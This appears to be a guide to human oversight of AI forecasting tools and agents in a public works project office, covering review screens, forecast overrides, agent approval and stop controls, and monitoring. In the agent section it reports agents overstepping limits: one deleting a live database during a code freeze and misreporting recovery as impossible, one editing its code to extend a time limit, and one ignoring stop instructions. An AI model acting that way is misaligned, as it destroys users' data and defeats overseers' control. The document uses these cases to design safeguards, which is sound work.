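*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and concluded that they should have focused on borderline cases and answers where the AI was likely to be weak.

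But finding an omission may require redoing some of the work. The analyst can limit this to the part that the tool probably does badly, which for the culvert is identifying risks specific to the site rather than routine ones such as late permits.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their feedback changed anything. Of the changes the researchers made to the interface in week nine, the tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing them with colleagues. A project office could offer a similar page, but it should not let reviewers filter the monthly sample, which has to stay random.

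One tutor found the two choices too restrictive and referred some decisions to teaching assistants, which suggests that reviewers want a way to escalate. Other problems did not come from the interface. The tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave, so they gave contradictory feedback. A PMO would have the same problem if it never defined which risks belong on a list. It could define them, for example, as any event with at least a 5% chance of costing £20,000 or more.

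The tutors used the new features for only about three weeks. Neither study measured how many of the AI's errors people caught, so both are better evidence of how reviewers experience the work than of how well they do it.

### What a review screen should show

For the culvert's risk list, the screen could contain the following.

| On the screen | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A notes box that opens before the AI's list and that the tool cannot read | Keeps the two judgements independent |
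| The source passage and its date beside each entry | Lets the analyst check the entry without relying on an explanation |
| The documents that the tool did not read | Suggests where to look for missing risks |
| The tool's past error rate for this type of output | Directs effort to its weak points |
| An empty section for missing risks | Requires the analyst to add some or state where they looked |
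| "Keep", "change", "remove" and "refer" for each entry | Gives an unsure analyst an alternative to guessing |
| The outcome of earlier corrections | Shows the analyst whether reviews make a difference |

A warning about a particular recommendation may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which included planted errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three different AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the trial cannot show which cue made the difference. On the culvert's list, a traffic light might flag the wrong survey. It would probably not reveal the gas main if none of the models had the utility drawing, and a green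 light could discourage the analyst from looking.

Two of the workshop groups left out an accept-or-reject choice for each test so that overseers would not go back to grading everything. That makes sense for 82 short answers, but when there are ten important recommendations a month, a decision on every entry is worth the extra clicks, because otherwise nobody can tell later which entries the analyst examined.

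## When a manager may override a forecast

Cost and date forecasts need their own rule about who may change them. A reviewer can check an entry on a risk list against a survey, but nobody can look up what a culvert will cost next year. A manager who changes the forecast may be acting on knowledge of the site, hope or a wish for funding, and a reviewer can't tell which from the new number.

### Why project forecasts run low

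The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) distinguishes two causes of low cost estimates, both of which lead to project overruns. In optimism bias, planners deceive themselves and believe the low figure. In strategic misrepresentation, they deliberately underestimate costs and overestimate benefits so that their project wins approval over a competitor's.

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) rejects optimism bias as the primary and single cause of inaccurate forecasts. It argues that experienced forecasters should know better, and that forecasters do not name optimism as a main cause when they explain their own errors. Neither argument is conclusive, because forecasters whose projects take years to finish get few chances to learn, and people rarely notice that they are deceiving themselves. Direct evidence of deliberate underestimation is also scarce. The paper cites only two studies,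 one British and one American, in which researchers got forecasters and managers to talk about it.

*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that errors of judgement such as optimism are the main cause in small projects that top management ignores, while political pressure is the main cause in big strategic ones. If so, the culvert's manager is more likely to be optimistic than dishonest. An optimist may change their mind on seeing what similar projects cost, but a manager who already knows that the figure is too low probably won't raise it unless someone else has to approve it.

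Reference class forecasting supplies that record. The forecaster chooses a group of similar completed projects, measures how far each finished above or below its estimate, and finds the increase, or uplift, that gives the desired level of confidence. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), which reports the first practical use of the method, draws on cost overruns in 172 road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 fixed links, such as bridges and tunnels. Suppose 16 of the public works office's last 20 drainage schemes cost no more than 25% above their first estimates. If the first estimate for the culvert was £3.6 million, its P80 forecast would be £4.5 million. That is close to the tool's £4.6 million and well above the earlier £4.0 million.

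The method ignores whatever is unusual about the new project, which is exactly what a good manager may know.

### What happens when people adjust forecasts

The best-known field evidence comes from product demand forecasting. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies, where planners could change forecasts produced by software. In three of the companies, the changes increased accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

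*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that planners at three of the companies, all manufacturers that forecast monthly, changed between 61% and 92% of forecasts. At the fourth, a retailer that forecast weekly, planners changed 8% of forecasts in one product group and 14% in another. In the table, the error is the gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales.

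| Change | Median size | Median error before | Median error after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 13.8% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.6% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 26.6% | 25.0% | 20.9% | 20.5% |

The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error but raised the mean error from 29.1% to 39.6%, because a minority of the changes were very inaccurate. Part of that rise comes from how error is measured, since a forecast can be more than 100% too high but never more than 100% too low. Acting too early does not fully explain the planners' mistakes, because after a change in the wrong direction, a third of the manufacturers' next changes were also wrong.

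Newer studies are less favourable to the planners. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes to the algorithm's forecasts typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less useful cues.

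The older studies mostly involved simple statistical tools, so people had more to add. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million AI forecasts at a large European retailer. Planners made large upward changes more often than large downward ones, but the upward changes were often inaccurate. On average, the planners did not make the forecasts more accurate.

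Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* points to studies in which people improved forecasts when they knew of a special event, such as a supplier strike, that the system had not accounted for. A manager who can name such an event therefore has a better case for changing a forecast than one who just thinks the figure is too high.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) studied how people combine AI advice with their own estimates. They asked 69 people on a university course to play a city manager and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. In each of 32 rounds, participants made a forecast, could see advice, and then made a final forecast. Average error fell in all three parts of the game, for example from 69.4 to 45.6 in the first part. The experiment had no comparison group without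 advice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

When participants saw recommendations from two AI sources, their own first forecast still made up about 35% of their final one. In some rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri set the two recommendations equally far above and below the right answer, so a simple average would have had no error. The participants didn't know this, and their final forecasts missed by 24.9 on average. The advice was scripted, and the errors of real tools don't cancel out this neatly. But the result shows how holding on to one's own estimate can bring back error that averaging the recommendations would remove.

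### What carries over to projects

An optimistic change to a demand forecast raises it, because everyone hopes to sell more, while an optimistic change to a project forecast lowers the cost or brings the date forward. A project office should therefore be most suspicious of changes in the direction that the manager would like. This is an inference from sales data, and nobody in these studies was seeking funding for a project. All the forecasters whom Fildes and colleagues interviewed said that accuracy was an aim of the process and that senior managers did not alter their final figures. Project managers may be under more pressure.

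How far ahead a forecast looks also affects whether a manager should override it. In a retail field experiment, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, 2023) found that human changes helped most with long horizons and low uncertainty, and least with short horizons and high uncertainty. Most projects combine a long horizon with high uncertainty, so this result doesn't show how much a manager's changes would help.

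The biggest difference is how soon feedback arrives. A demand planner learns within weeks whether changing a forecast helped, while a project manager may wait three years and then move to a different kind of project. Fildes and colleagues found that a statistical correction for bias improved the adjusted forecasts, but an office that finishes ten projects a year has too little data to estimate a correction for each manager. The office can collect more data by also scoring forecasts of nearer events, such as next quarter's spending or the date of the next milestone.

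### Four override rules

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | A forecast that everyone knows is wrong staying in the plan | Lets through optimism and deliberate underestimates, with no record of why |
| Override with a written reason | Changes based on a hunch | A few minutes each time; some managers will keep a bad forecast to avoid the form |
| Bounded change, such as 5% either way | One large distortion | Blocks the manager who knows of a large, real change |
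| Approval by an independent person | The manager's own interests deciding the figure | A second person's time, some delay, and the risk that this person knows less |

It is reasonable to let managers freely override a forecast that affects only their own plan for next week. For any forecast that reaches a sponsor, the office needs at least a written reason for the override that cites a specific event and includes evidence.

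Even a small effort can deter people. In some rounds of the city manager game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see one recommendation. They saw it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code and 24.6% with a ten-character code, partly because more attempts failed with the longer code. The tasks also changed with the code length, and an office form has no countdown, but the form should still be short.

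A limit on how far managers can change a forecast may make the tool more acceptable to them. A 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which Liu and Sinchaisri cite, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. However, a limit permits the small changes that often made forecasts worse in the 2009 study and forbids the large ones that tended to help. A manager can also get round it by making repeated small changes. Three monthly cuts of 5% would take the culvert's forecast from £4.6 million to £3.94 million, so the office would have to measure the limit from the tool's current figure, not from last month's adjusted one. It works better to require someone else's approval for changes above the limit, say 10%, than to forbid them.

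Independent approval addresses strategic misrepresentation most directly, but the approver can be optimistic too. In *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) ran laboratory experiments in which a supervisor chose between an AI forecast and a planner's revision. Even when supervisors saw how often revisions improved forecasts overall, they showed signs of over-optimism. In a second experiment, supervisors made more use of guidance that broke this record down by the direction and size of the revision, as long as the differences were large enough to stand out. The PMO should give its approver a record broken down the same way.

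Hong Kong applies independent approval to every large public works project. According to the Development Bureau's *Replies to supplementary written questions raised by Legislative Council Members*, a central office examines each capital works project that needs funding approval from the legislature's finance committee. Over two financial years, it examined 63 projects and cut about HK$31.6 billion, or 14%, from estimates of HK$228 billion. The bureau counts this as a saving, but the figures don't show whether the lower estimates were more accurate. Departments that expect a cut may also ask for more to begin with. Cutting estimates makes some sense in Hong Kong, where the average project costs less than forecast, but it would make forecasts worse where projects usually overrun.

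For the public works office, a written reason is enough for a manager to change a routine forecast by up to 10%. Larger changes go to the PMO analyst. Top-tier forecasts already need the analyst's sign-off, whatever the size of the change. In every case, the office should keep the tool's original figure beside the new one.

### What Hong Kong does with its alerts

Another approach leaves the project team's forecast in place but requires senior people to review it when it conflicts with the data. Hong Kong's early-warning system does this for public works. According to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Recent Consultancy Projects*, the system was introduced in October 2018 and draws on the spending patterns of projects completed over 20 years.

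The system gives a project a red flag if its spending falls in the lowest or highest 5% of the historical range, and an amber flag if it falls outside the middle 40% but not in those extremes. Heads of department review amber projects and act to get them back on course. Red projects go to regular meetings chaired by the Permanent Secretary for Development (Works), as APM describes. If today's projects spend like past ones, 10% will be red and 50% amber. An office with 40 projects would then have four red and 20 amber, too many for one senior person to examine properly.

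One project with an approved estimate of HK$5.2 billion had spent 1% of its money after 29% of its planned time. The team expected spending to catch up later, but the system raised a red flag, which sent the project to the Permanent Secretary's meeting, where senior managers would probably ask whether spending could speed up as promised. This is a good use of an alert because it makes the team defend its forecast without automatically overriding it. APM does not report what the meeting decided or whether spending caught up. It also gives the project a budget of HK$4.0 billion and an AI forecast of HK$5.1 billion, so it's unclear whether the AI forecast was for an overrun.

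APM credits the system with saving nearly €1.5 billion a year across more than 500 projects, but doesn't compare them with similar projects that didn't use it. Its developers report in *AI in action* that it was as accurate as the best human cost estimates, which is a reason for managers to take a forecast seriously even when they disagree with it. They may still have good reasons to disagree. PolyU notes that works departments liked the system, but that it needed separate spending patterns for different types of project and contract, and for hospitals in particular. The manager of a hospital project could therefore have been right to object that spending on hospitals follows a different pattern.

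### Calculating the value added by overrides

An office can check whether its managers' changes to the tool's forecasts help by calculating forecast value added, which is the tool's average error minus the average error after the changes. A positive result means the changes reduced the average error.

| Project | Tool's forecast | Manager's forecast | Actual time | Tool's error | Manager's error | Value added |
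|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road repair | 24 months | 22 months | 27 months | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| School extension | 30 months | 28 months | 31 months | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Drainage scheme | 18 months | 20 months | 21 months | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Average | | | | 2.33 | 3.0 | −0.67 |

The manager's three changes made the forecasts worse by two-thirds of a month on average. Moving the finish date later improved one forecast, but moving it earlier made the other two worse. The office should therefore calculate value added separately for later and earlier dates, because the average alone might lead it to ban overrides that improve forecasts.

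Three projects are far too few to judge the manager. If the school extension had taken 28 months instead of 31, the tool's average error would have been 2.67 months and the manager's 2.0, so the manager's changes would have helped. The forecast can also affect the result. A team working to a 22-month plan may hurry and finish sooner than it would under a 24-month plan, which makes the manager's optimism look less wrong than it was.

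This calculation suits forecasts of the most likely cost or date. It penalises P80 forecasts unfairly, because they should be too high four times out of five. Statisticians score such forecasts with pinball loss, which for a P80 multiplies the error by 0.8 if the forecast was too low and by 0.2 if it was too high. Suppose the manager cuts the culvert's P80 forecast from £4.6 million to £4.0 million and the work costs £4.3 million. Both figures are £300,000 out, but the tool's forecast gets a penalty of £60,000 and the manager's gets £240,000.

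## Approving and stopping AI agents that act in project systems

The public works office has now bought a version of its tool that is an AI agent. It can move a start date in the schedule, email the contractor and close an entry in the risk register before anyone reads its output. The contractor may cancel a crane because of the email. APM advises projects to govern such agents separately, with a defined scope, a way for people to override them and a record of their actions.

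In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 analysis for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people who use an agent delegate judgement as well as work. The user sets a goal, and the agent turns it into a plan and then into actions, with room for error at each step. They divide oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs and auditing its work afterwards. In their view, people can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have some control over it. The fieldwork they draw on, from a computational biology laboratory, shows how oversight becomes difficult but not how often it fails.

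### One rescheduling task

In the office's example, the gas company has to move a gas main before the contractor can dig up the culvert. It promised to do this by 2 November but now offers 23 November. The project manager asks the agent to reschedule the three-week job around the new date.

The agent plans 24 actions: 16 date changes, four changes to crew assignments, three messages (to the contractor, the gas company and local residents) and one edit that closes the gas main's entry in the risk register. The work would now finish on 11 December, but the road closure permit expires on 4 December, and the agent has no access to permits.

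The manager can step in at six points. The delays below are rough guesses for this example.

| Point | What the manager sees | Delay | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | What the agent may read, change and send | An hour at the start, then a few minutes when the job changes | The limits are too wide, or exist only as an instruction |
| Approve the plan | All the intended changes together | Ten minutes | The plan looks sensible but omits the permit |
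| Approve an action | One change or message, with buttons to allow or reject it | A minute each, plus the wait for an answer | The manager approves out of habit |
| Watch | A running log, or alerts | The manager's attention for the whole run | The log is too long or moves too fast |
| Stop | A control that cuts off the agent's access | Seconds, then time to sort out a half-finished job | The control doesn't work, or the email has already gone |
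| Undo | The old schedule and a list of changes | Minutes for the schedule, days for effects outside the office | The contractor has already cancelled the crane |

### Limits and the Replit incident

Limits on an AI agent keep working when nobody is watching if software enforces them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, but nothing in the system enforced it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

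According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and Lemkin had repeated his instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only text in a conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce it. Lemkin also had not realised that the app used one database for both development and live data. No permission setting kept the agent out of the live data.

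Replit responded by separating the development and live databases. According to its current documentation, the agent can edit the development database, while people edit live data by hand. The agent's changes can still reach the live database, because publishing the app also applies changes to the database's structure, including deleted columns and tables. The person who publishes therefore needs to see a list of those changes first.

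The public works office can apply the same principle by having the agent work on a draft copy of the schedule. The agent's account can change the draft but not the live schedule, so a person has to publish the result. The agent should also be unable to change its account's limits. Passi and Singh describe a research agent, built by Sakana AI, that tried to edit its code to extend a time limit when its experiments ran too long.

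Other evidence also suggests that an instruction is not enough. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. This figure comes from tests, so it does not predict how often a scheduling agent would exceed its authority.

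Firm limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes closed environments as safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new capability. An office that finds this tedious may give the agent broad access as a temporary measure and never narrow it.

### Approving the plan

The manager is most likely to notice the permit problem in the plan, where all the changes appear together. People seem to read plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Users probably rejected some of those plans because their preferences had changed rather than because of errors.

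An early check also makes sense because agents often go wrong early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems. In the larger of its two collections, the original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. An AI model classified the faults, but its results broadly matched earlier human labels.

The line "move excavation to 23 November" would not reveal the permit problem, so the office can require the plan to state assumptions and missing information, such as "assumes the road can stay closed until 11 December; permit not checked". The manager could instead specify everything in the original request, but Passi and Singh warn that this can take so much effort that delegating is no longer worthwhile.

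### Approving each action

Before an agent emails a contractor, the manager might see the draft and buttons for approving or rejecting it. *Permission modes*, a guide to the data company Snowflake's agent, lists four choices: allow once, allow for the session, always allow, and reject. Some tools ask every time, regardless of the user's earlier choices. An office should treat internal and external email as separate tools. Otherwise, a manager who clicks "always allow" on a reminder to a colleague could also be allowing messages to clients.

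Each approval request makes the agent wait. If the manager is on site all afternoon, ten minutes of computer work may not finish until the next morning. Vorwerck notes in *Running auto mode in production* that approving every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once.

Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with an agent, and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a separate AI model screens each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' judgement to this check would have helped very little,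 since they refused only six of the 116 commands it missed.

Anthropic sells the product with the automatic check. The testers also had no work of their own at risk, so a manager protecting a real project might review requests more carefully. But managers also get tired, and automation bias would make them more likely to accept a plausible request. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automatic check still missed 11% of the commands.

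An automatic check of this kind may be less useful for schedules, because a wrong date does not look dangerous the way a command to delete a database does. "Finish on 11 December" looks wrong only to someone who knows about the permit. Approving the 16 date changes one at a time would not help much either, because each is consistent with the others.

### Watching the agent and reading its log

A complete activity log can be too long to use. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages over this simple question, and the log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. Someone following such a log live has as much to read and less time to react.

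Reading only the result is quicker but can miss a faulty method. In the biology laboratory, an agent that had to average the movements of a group of fruit flies used only one fly's data, and by luck its answer was close enough to pass the test. Similarly, a scheduling agent could produce the right finish date by copying a neighbouring project's dates, then fail on the next job.

Passi and Singh recommend showing the few signs that matter most. One biologist in the laboratory checked a graph of a fly's left and right legs, which should move alternately. For the culvert, a single chart could show the new work dates against permits, public holidays and crew availability. The project manager would see at once that the last week of work falls outside the permit. Small errors can still go unnoticed in such a chart. In the laboratory, the graph could look plausible even if the labels were shifted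 by one video frame.

### Three experiments on finding an agent's errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once, using the agent's ordinary display of steps, summaries and screenshots. One of nine attempts to add a pizza to an online basket went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers. The third task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it instead. Three participants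 noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which only two participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items in the basket when there were two, and the participant believed the log.

The second study tested three ways of summarising finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each display was used with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests that a tidy account of the steps can make a mistake in one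 of them harder to notice.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full log. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
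| Confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. Participants were faster and more confident with the new display but didn't catch more errors. With so few participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance.

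One likely reason for the extra confidence is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. A project office could keep the list of assumptions but show a tick only after a person or separate software has checked the requirement. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, and software-generated summaries could add mistakes.

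These were web tasks with older AI models, so the error rates are weak evidence of how a current scheduling agent would perform. A better agent would make fewer mistakes, but Passi and Singh argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent.

### Stopping the agent

A stop control has to work even when the agent does not follow instructions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. SmarterArticles recounts that the agent started deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer hosting it. The instruction to wait had apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory because her inbox was so large.

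The office's stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access to the schedule and email instead of sending the agent a message. It should also work from a phone. Passi and Singh recommend naming in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access and demand that it redo the work. Every project manager should be able to stop an agent on their own project immediately, even though only the head of the PMO can suspend the tool for the whole office.

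An agent stopped partway through updating a schedule may leave, for example, nine new dates and seven old ones. Its log should list the completed actions so that the manager can decide whether to finish the update or reverse it.

Agents can also stop themselves to ask a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful but does not replace a stop button, because an agent may not detect that it needs to ask. The scheduling agent, for example, would have no reason to ask about a permit it had never read.

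### Undoing the result

Lemkin recovered his data by hand, although the agent had told him this was impossible. An office should therefore rely on its own tested backup procedure, not the agent's advice.

Restoring a backup can also cause data loss. Replit asks users to type "restore" before it switches a database to an older copy, and users who want the newer data back then need the company's support team. If the public works office restored last night's copy of a schedule shared by 40 projects, it would also erase what other managers had entered today. The office should be able to undo the agent's changes as a group without undoing anyone else's.

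Even then, undoing may not fix the cause. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. If the office restores the culvert's schedule without telling the agent about the permit, the agent may produce the same plan again.

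Effects outside the agent's own system are harder to reverse. Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent may repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Here, the contractor could receive the same email twice. Correcting a wrong date also does not bring back a crane that another customer has since hired. The agent should therefore draft external messages and send them only after someone has approved the new schedule.

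### Approve each action or set firm limits

Experienced users of AI agents tend to approve fewer actions in advance. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures, newer users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening, but the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. In August 2026, the company began making automatic checks the default.

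Across nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 80% appeared to have some safeguard, 73% had some human involvement and 0.8% were irreversible. An AI model classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so the irreversible share could be higher in project work. For the culvert, three of the 24 actions would count as irreversible.

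Requiring approval for each action lets a person prevent mistakes that nobody anticipated when setting the limits. For instance, the manager may know that residents have already complained about the road closure and that a cheerful message about three more weeks would make things worse. This works only if requests are rare enough for the manager to read them properly.

The argument for giving agents wide permissions within firm limits is that the limits are as strict on the fiftieth action as on the first, and that people have fewer decisions to make, so they can give each one more attention. However, an agent can still do harm within its limits, and somebody has to foresee which actions to forbid. Anthropic argues for fewer approval requests but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

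Most project agents need a mixture. As with the review tiers for recommendations, the choice depends on the likely harm and how easily the office could reverse it.

| Action | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| Read schedules, find clashes, write drafts | No approval; keep a log |
| Change dates or crews in the draft schedule | No approval, within the project's own tasks |
| Publish the draft to the live schedule | One approval for all the changes, with assumptions listed |
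| Add a risk or a note to the register | No approval; notify the risk's owner |
| Close a risk or lower its rating | Approval by the risk's owner |
| Message a client, contractor or resident | A person reads and approves each message |
| Commit money, cancel a contract, delete records | The agent has no permission |

Under these rules, the culvert job needs five approvals instead of 24: one for the schedule, three for the messages and one for the risk register. The schedule approval matters most, and the manager should give it first. That way, the manager can catch the unchecked permit before the contractor receives an email and while the crane is still booked.

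## Checking the AI tool over its working life

In the public works office, the head of the PMO is responsible for systemic oversight. This includes comparing many forecasts with what happened, to find out whether the tool is usually too optimistic about drainage schemes. The analyst can't tell this from one review of the culvert's finish date, however careful it is.

### Faults that appear only across projects

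A tool may forecast road repairs well and drainage schemes badly. If most of the office's projects are road repairs, the average error will look acceptable, and each drainage manager will see only one late project. *Construction cost performance under quality-gated framework*, a study of 110 Norwegian road projects, found that a project's setting affected how its cost developed, so the PMO may also need to group projects by size or location.

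Accuracy can also decline as conditions change, which engineers call drift. If the city's permit office starts taking ten weeks instead of four, a model trained on older projects will keep allowing four. Drift can be hard to see. *Deep Incremental Learning of Imbalanced Data for Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction* (2023) took a model that predicts which software changes contain defects and tested it, without further updates, on progressively later work from ten projects. The model's F1 score, which reflects both missed defects and false alarms, was consistently lower in the later periods for seven projects. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks risky changes above safe ones, was consistently lower for only four. An office that tracked only AUC could have missed the decline in some projects.

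A supplier's update can change the tool overnight. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025. One participant described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and of ensuring that an organisation can monitor new features before using them. Suppose an update in June moves the tool's dates for school extensions three weeks earlier. Each new date looks plausible, and a manager who notices the change may welcome it.

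### Testing before use

Before relying on the tool, the PMO can have it forecast finished projects using only the data that existed at the time. Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019), in *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*, trained models only on earlier data and tested them only on later data. The models' performance varied with the period tested, so the PMO should test the tool on projects from several periods.

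The tool's forecasts also need a simple baseline for comparison. *A Capacity-Aware Parr Model for Agile Projects* (2026) proposes comparing a forecasting model with the median remaining duration of comparable past projects. If the tool isn't more accurate than that median, the office has little reason to use its dates. The paper also cautions that data from one project can't show that a model works across projects.

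A supplier may offer test results from simulated projects instead. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (2025) tested models on simulated projects of 50 to 200 activities, and their 90% ranges contained the true value about 90% of the time, as they should. But simulated projects follow rules chosen by researchers, and a real drainage scheme may be late for reasons the simulation didn't include.

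Tests on finished projects can overstate the tool's accuracy, because the supplier may have trained the tool on those projects, or a language model's training data may include a news report of when the school opened. The PMO should therefore also run a trial for a few months in which the tool forecasts live projects but nobody acts on the forecasts.

The office should set the pass mark before it sees any results. Salgado-Criado expects organisations that use AI to define acceptable operating ranges for their own setting and to keep reassessing them.

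### Keeping a log

For each forecast, the log should record the project type, the tool's version, the data it used, its original figure, the figure people adopted, any action they took in response, and the outcome. The original figure is needed because this check assesses the tool, not managers' overrides.

Norway keeps central records, though for estimates made by people rather than AI. Consultants who review its large state projects must submit all project data to one database, according to the Concept research programme's *The quality assurance scheme*. Logs kept by project teams are less dependable. *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, a 2025 study by Welde, Aass and Haaskjold of cost control in 20 Norwegian road, rail, building and IT projects, found that change logs often omitted who made a decision, what it cost or when it happened. The office's software should therefore record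 the version and date automatically, so that people need to write down only what they did and why.

### Are the P80 dates right?

Forecasts are calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If the tool's P80 dates are sound, about 16 of 20 projects should finish by them. Suppose only 11 do. If the projects are independent, the chance of 11 or fewer is:

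P(X ≤ 11) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(20 − k), for k from 0 to 11, ≈ 1%

Here X is the number of projects that finish by their P80 dates, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k projects from 20. The 1% is the chance that a sound tool would produce a result this poor, not the chance that the tool is sound. A result of 14 or fewer would be unremarkable, because a sound tool would do that badly about 20% of the time.

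Too many projects finishing by their P80 dates can also be a sign of a fault. If the dates were accurate, all 20 projects would finish by them only about 1% of the time, so a perfect record suggests that the dates are too cautious.

The calculation doesn't hold when projects share delays. Suppose the 20 projects fall into five groups of four, each group depends on one contractor, and all four projects in a group finish on time or late together. The chance of 11 or fewer finishing on time then rises to about 6%, even if every P80 date is sound. A citywide flood or strike could weaken the evidence further.

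The PMO's next step is to divide the result by project type.

| Project type | Finished by P80 date | Expected from a sound tool |
|---|---|---|
| Road repairs | 9 of 10 | 8 |
| Drainage schemes | 1 of 7 | 5.6 |
| School extensions | 1 of 3 | 2.4 |
| All | 11 of 20 | 16 |

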